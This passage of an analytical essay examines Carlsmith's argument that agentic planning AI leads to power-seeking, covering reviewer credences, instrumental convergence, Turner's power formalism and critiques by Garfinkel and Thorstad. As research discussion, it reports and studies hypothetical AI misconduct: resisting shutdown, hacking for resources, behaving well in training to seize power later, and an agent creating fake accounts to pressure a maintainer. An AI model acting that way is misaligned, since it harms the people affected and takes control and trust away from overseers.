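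The company could have a manager choose between the plans. Carlsmith thinks this kind of human involvement could be a useful check and could reduce the role of fully automated APS systems. But he also thinks companies may come under pressure to remove people as AI gets faster and waiting for them causes more delay. The manager's involvement may also make no difference if they approve 400 plans a day without really reading them.

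Garfinkel expected a lot of modularity and thought it might change the risk considerably. On the Open Philanthropy form, he pointed out that large networks of people and machines already do much of the work that grants power. The International Space Station, for example, took thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software. If AI systems take over such work in a similar form, institutions may be a better comparison for them than human psychology or evolution. Dangerous behaviour might then come more from how people connect the models than from how they train each one, which would make keeping humans in the loop a more promising safeguard. He suggested that a loose network of thousands of models perhaps shouldn't count as an APS system.

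Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that you would often get its behaviour wrong if you treated it as a really big human. But he didn't want people to conclude that modular systems have none of the problems he describes. If engineers can't write the basic thinking by hand and have to train networks to do it, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the modules. Engineers could then have trouble understanding both the networks and the organisation they form. He also thought engineers might be able to build the larger planner from modules that are each limited or short-sighted.

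Loosening the definition to count modular systems therefore makes the second premise easier to believe and the later ones harder, as any other loosening would.

### How much depends on the 80%

Carlsmith gave the second premise a credence of 80%, and so did the median reviewer. Of the eleven reviewers who rated it separately, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland were the most confident, at 90%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it 20% and wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness a system needs. The table shows how each credence would change Carlsmith's overall estimate if his other five numbers stayed the same.

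| Credence in strong incentives | Reviewers | Carlsmith's total becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Thorstad | 1.3% |
| 50% | Nanda, two anonymous reviewers | 3.2% |
| 65% | Levinstein | 4.2% |
| 80% | Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Tarsney, Wallace | 5.1% |
| 90% | Kokotajlo, Lifland | 5.8% |

Raising the probability of this premise from 80% to 100% would only raise Carlsmith's total to 6.4%, so the premise can lower his estimate much more than it can raise it. Differences over this premise also don't explain most of the disagreement between reviewers. Garfinkel gave it the same 80% as Carlsmith and ended up with a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, while Kokotajlo gave it 90% and ended up with 65%.

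The table probably exaggerates the effect of a low credence in strong incentives, because catastrophe could still happen without them. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument without the incentives premise and lowers his credence in the alignment premise from 40% to 35%. He reasons that, without strong incentives, unsafe systems are less likely to seem attractive enough to deploy. If we take these rough numbers literally, he would give the alignment premise 15% in a world without strong incentives, since 80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%. In this shorter argument, changing the credence in strong incentives from 80% to 20% would cut the total from about 4.6% to 2.6%, a much smaller fall than in the table.

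The 80% figure came up again in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an August 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Yudkowsky criticised Carlsmith's 5% estimate for including "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this was false, because strong incentives to build something aren't the same as someone trying to build it, and "APS system" is much narrower than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

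The commenter who corrected him would have put the premise at about 90%, or perhaps 95%. When someone offered to bet on it, with $1 billion of annual spending as the threshold, the commenter said they had a much larger sum in mind. They had little doubt that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system. Their remaining doubt was that by the time anyone can build one, a system that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive, such as one that plans without an accurate model of what power would do for it. They also complained, reasonably, that Carlsmith barely indicates what counts as "strong" incentives.

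### What people are building in late 2026

OpenAI now offers its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

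Like the agent that moved the website, these very probably plan in Carlsmith's sense at least sometimes. Carlsmith had used software development to warn against assuming that a task needs planning, since GPT-3-like systems could write code and nobody could tell whether they planned. For day-long jobs, though, developers now use agents that make and revise plans.

The reasons Carlsmith and Garfinkel each preferred for expecting planners seem to hold for these agents. People pay for them because they want a system that can carry a task through. Companies build them by training a general model on text and then on tasks, which is close to the route Carlsmith described as the cheapest way to automate many jobs.

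Some very valuable AI systems don't plan. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts where a storm will go, and people decide what to do about it. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Through early September, it predicted storms' paths up to 30% better at five days than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026).

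This doesn't count against the premise, because Carlsmith expected such systems to play a key role in the economy anyway. If his premise were false, these systems would be "basically the only game in town". That clearly isn't so in 2026, when companies can build planners and millions of people want to use them.

The market evidence is less clear about full APS systems, which also need advanced capability. AI may already meet part of this standard, since it solved some famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but scientific research involves more than proving theorems.

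Sales figures are even weaker evidence of strategic awareness. A current agent could probably predict, about as well as most people, what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted a shutdown. But it may not use those predictions when it plans a shopping trip, and its user isn't paying for that. There could be a large market for agents that plan well within a job but take little account of their own position.

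Still, strategy work for a company or an army requires a good model of who has power and how to get it, and developers who train agents on general text will find it hard to leave that knowledge out. Carlsmith's 80% therefore looks a little low now. Something like 90% or 95% fits the evidence better, which would raise his original total to about 6%.

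## Whether agentic planning leads to power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument depends on agentic planning because a planner can notice that power would help it. A strategically aware planner can predict what it could achieve with more money, more computing power or no off-switch. If one of these would serve its objectives, the planner can pursue it even if nobody ever rewarded it for doing so.

### The claim and the prediction behind it

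A system that can notice the value of power might still not seek it. Carlsmith bridges this gap with a hypothesis he calls Instrumental Convergence. It concerns how an APS system would respond to any input that the laws of physics allow, including inputs it will never receive. It has two conditions:

- the system would show misaligned behaviour on some of these inputs;
- some of that behaviour would involve strategically aware planning in pursuit of problematic objectives.

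If both are true, we should expect the system, "in general and by default", to seek power in unintended ways on some of these inputs too.

Carlsmith argues that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, because an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". His main examples, which he takes from the researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, include staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming smarter, and acquiring technology and resources.

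The hypothesis depends on a prediction about particular situations. By default, we should expect a system to seek power in a situation if:

- it would be planning there in pursuit of problematic objectives;
- seeking power there would promote those objectives;
- the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this.

Carlsmith says he tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that such predictions would hold, but he warns that the predictions may fail under looser definitions. For example, the agent that moved a website to a new server plans in a loose sense, but it wouldn't necessarily spot every kind of power that might help with the move.

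Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. A planner with bad objectives doesn't have to seek power. The claim is a generalisation about a wide variety of APS systems, and it could turn out to be false.

### Three versions of the electrical grid

Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and could be very harmful, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to work out how to supply town A, or resisted when its operators tried to remove it from the grid. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system that doesn't seek power is much less dangerous, because people can more easily contain the damage.

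Now suppose an APS system plans strategically to supply town A but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce such a system, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they see. But the system would have to understand the world well enough to see how power could help town A, and still ignore this whenever it plans. Carlsmith allowed that this might be easy to train for, though it felt to him like "a delicate dance".

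A third system might consider seeking power and reject it because any plan to hack into more computers would score so badly on its criteria that power wouldn't serve its objectives overall. This system would still neglect town B. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of building such a system is closely related to the difficulty of giving AI systems good objectives in general.

Garfinkel thought this third kind of system was easy to imagine. On the Open Philanthropy form, he described a robot that learns from human feedback not to be violent and not to use fire exits. It gets plenty of feedback about violence, but its training environment has only one fire exit, so it learns to avoid only that door. In a new building, it walks through other fire exits but still doesn't hurt anyone. It is misaligned without seeking power, and it doesn't have to ignore anything.

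Carlsmith agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a prohibition could leave gaps. For example, a system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead. Developers also can't train a system to avoid everything that resembles power-seeking, because they probably want it to survive and learn useful things.

### Couch potatoes, chess queens and toy cars

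Garfinkel's example is a couch potato who spends most of the day playing video games. He runs errands, sometimes sees people, and thinks about going to the gym before deciding to stay in. He plans and is strategically aware, but he isn't a threat to anyone. Garfinkel worried that talking about "objectives" makes a system like this seem very hard to build, as if it required strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and balancing them so well that it barely moves. A couch potato's inactivity doesn't depend on that kind of balance.

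Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so even a couch potato seeks power when it takes little enough effort. It is harder to build a couch potato that also outperforms the best humans at science, hacking or military strategy, because such a system might be able to gain many more kinds of power with little effort. He admitted that many excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it much more power-seeking.

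The jumping jacks example shows only that the couch potato would accept power that someone offers him. Carlsmith needs more than that, because the concern is that AI might take power people don't want to give up, and many people who would accept the money wouldn't steal it.

Garfinkel's point that enough experience can replace planning applies here too. If keeping the queen helps win at chess, a system that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen. One of Carlsmith's own examples also supports this point. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps, but Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning they did.

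Carlsmith didn't answer the chess example directly, beyond his general point that a planner can notice the value of power. But a chess system can lose its queen thousands of times while it learns. Garfinkel himself pointed out that a Bond villain who had to learn world conquest by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike, would probably get caught. A planner could work out its first serious attempt at gaining power in advance, without any visible failures.

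Another of Garfinkel's examples is a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on makes a huge number of journeys possible, so doing so would serve almost any goal about the car's movements. But if people give the car negative feedback whenever it turns its engine on, it will soon learn not to. Giving the car many more speeds to choose from would make the engine more useful without making this any harder to learn.

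Carlsmith found the toy car example useful, but his main worry was that training could reward good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning. A planner might behave well during training because it expects to gain power later, and training would reinforce that reasoning. The toy car doesn't plan, so it can't behave well for that reason.

Carlsmith prefers the version of the argument that involves planning, but in a footnote he sketches one that doesn't mention it. If a system reliably brings about some outcome in many complex situations, we might expect it to do so in a new one too, even if this requires seeking power. The footnote's version gives a weaker reason for concern if the system's designers trained it to get the outcome without any visible power-seeking.

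### Thorstad and Gallow on the missing argument

Even if power would help an agent, it may not want to pay the price of getting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- "Goal Realization": power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- "Goal Pursuit": a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
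- "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit": they are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the argument for existential risk needs the third claim, and that the leading arguments for that claim don't establish it.

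People often defend the claim that agentic planning leads to power-seeking by saying that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be minor, since a system could be misaligned just by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent that learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he says the known cases are far less severe than the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

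He expects systems that understand people to do better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about a hypothetical case may not match its behaviour during a task. Carlsmith had also pointed out that an AI can understand what people want without sharing those goals.

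Thorstad is right that catastrophic power-seeking needs its own argument. But Carlsmith's Instrumental Convergence claim covers power-seeking of any size, including a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. His later premises cover whether the power-seeking reaches a catastrophic scale.

Some researchers have tried to make the case for power-seeking mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define an agent's power in a given state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

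Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. Suppose it values being shut down at 3, two of the states in the left room at 2 each, and two in the right room at 1 each. It will shut down. But if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will go right. Because there is only one shutdown state and several others, most ways of rearranging the values favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result: under certain conditions, at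 least as many rearrangements favour the action that leaves more options as favour the one that leaves fewer.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he thinks it does little to show that AI systems would disempower humans. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents would go there. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if agents would realise that all the sheep-counting is much the same, we can't predict what they will do from the number of options.

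An agent also acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. The theorem would be more informative about real systems if training could easily have given them the rearranged values. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith accepts Garfinkel's similar point that a particular car may work even though most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car. He says it is an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives reliably enough.

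In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards preserving its desires. But he concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. Some dispute whether his models include the right choices, since instrumental convergence is mainly about getting into a better position to act later.

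According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options but doubts that this would favour disempowering humans, partly because disempowering them could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Power is useless for some goals. If an agent only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling resources would delay the delivery. Carlsmith's prediction applies only when power would promote the agent's objectives, so cases like this limit how often it applies without refuting it. An agent that has to make a company grow over the next five years has much more use for power than one fetching milk.

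### The conditions that replaced a single property

In the 2024 post, Carlsmith complained that arguments for AI risk often move quickly from "goal-directedness" to the conclusion that an AI will try to take over, without examining the trade-offs the AI would face. He called his own earlier report "somewhat guilty" of this.

In a comment, Carlsmith conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the report. It had argued from misaligned behaviour on some possible inputs to power-seeking on some possible inputs, but safety depends on the inputs a system will actually receive. For those inputs, he thought the report listed challenges more than it argued directly. He also pointed out that it had discussed ways to change a system's incentives, such as making sure the system would get caught.

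In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. The 2024 post focuses on AI systems that try to take over the world, while the 2025 essay covers unintended and problematic power-seeking more generally. Their conditions are nearly the same:

| Group | Condition | What it requires |
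|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning capability | The system can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out |
| Agency | Planning-driven behaviour | Planning drives what the system does in this case |
| Agency | Coherent execution | The system doesn't later abandon or undermine its plan |
| Agency | Considering power | Its search includes a plan to seek power, so it has to know enough to recognise one |
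| Motivation | Consequentialism | It cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world |
| Motivation | Time horizon | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to get power and use it |
| Incentives | Rationality | Its best plan for seeking power beats its best alternative overall |

A system's incentive to seek power depends on how satisfied it is with the alternative of not seeking it, how much it wants what power would bring ("ambition"), and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power ("inhibition"). It also depends on the system's chance of success and how bad failure would be.

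Carlsmith gives the example of an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She would get about $10 million but have to go on the run, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose keeping her job is worth 20 to her, the money is worth 100, her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 30 from that, and failure is worth −80. Stealing is then worth half of 70 minus half of 80, or −5, which is less than 20, so she keeps her job. If she were 99% sure of success, stealing would be worth about 68.5, and she would do it.

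Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies on a similar assumption that success is almost certain. In that argument, the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways, so it hardly needs to worry about failure and can probably find a method that avoids anything it dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for power could then be enough to motivate a takeover.

Bostrom imagined an AI that takes over the world to check and recheck that it has made at least one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that takeover would be less appealing if the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. One commenter on the 2024 post argued that an AI might prefer to cooperate even if takeover were easy, since it could sell its services and buy paperclips legally.

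Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AI systems that can carry out long and complicated tasks. He is much less sure that they will meet the incentive condition, even if they are superintelligent. Planning is still necessary for the kind of power-seeking he has in mind, but it predicts much less by itself than his 2021 claim suggested.

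### When people do the planning

An AI system could also help cause a catastrophe without doing any planning, because people could do the planning themselves. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but has no goals of its own. Officials would decide which governments to infiltrate, when to act and how to avoid detection, and the system would carry out the work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, similarly relied on years of human planning. If AI could be used this way on a much larger scale, a catastrophe might happen before anyone builds an APS system.

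This doesn't conflict much with Carlsmith's argument. He says he is examining one specific worry and that there are many others, including other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. His premises concern power-seeking that a system's designers didn't intend, whereas the officials intend theirs. He doesn't claim that AI is dangerous only when it plans, which is the claim the example would refute.

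The officials and their system might together count as an agentic planner, since Carlsmith allows planners to have parts that don't plan. But he classes agents made up largely of people, such as companies and nations, as human. The distinction also matters for prevention, because governments can police the officials, who can direct only a limited amount of activity at once, while an APS system could work without them. But an AI that reliably does what its users want would not protect against users like these officials.

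### Planning for power or reckless pursuit of a task

When an AI system seeks influence that nobody meant it to have, it can be hard to tell whether it was planning to gain power or just pursuing a task recklessly. In one hypothetical case, an AI agent has to get its code accepted into a software project. The project's maintainer refuses, so the agent creates fake accounts and uses them to pressure the maintainer.

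The fake accounts would fit Carlsmith's broad idea of power-seeking, since his examples include impersonating humans and causing people to do things for an AI. They would also look planned, because pressuring a maintainer is mainly useful as a step towards something else. But nothing in this story suggests that the agent wants lasting power, or influence for anything beyond its task.

The agent's behavior would therefore be better described as reckless pursuit of a task than as a plan to gain power over people in general. In Carlsmith's newer terms, the agent has too little inhibition but shows no sign of great ambition.

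But an agent can be reckless and still seek power in the way that worries Carlsmith. He never assumed that an AI would want power for its own sake, and an agent that pressures a maintainer so that it can finish its task is using influence as a means to an end. A real case like this would be some evidence that his prediction can hold on a small scale. It would be much weaker evidence about large-scale power-seeking, which would usually require a system to care about outcomes further in the future.

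The agent might also have learned pressure tactics as a habit, much as a chess system can learn to protect its queen. Researchers could test this by changing the situation so that pressuring the maintainer clearly wouldn't help. An agent that was planning should usually stop creating fake accounts, while one acting from habit would be more likely to continue.
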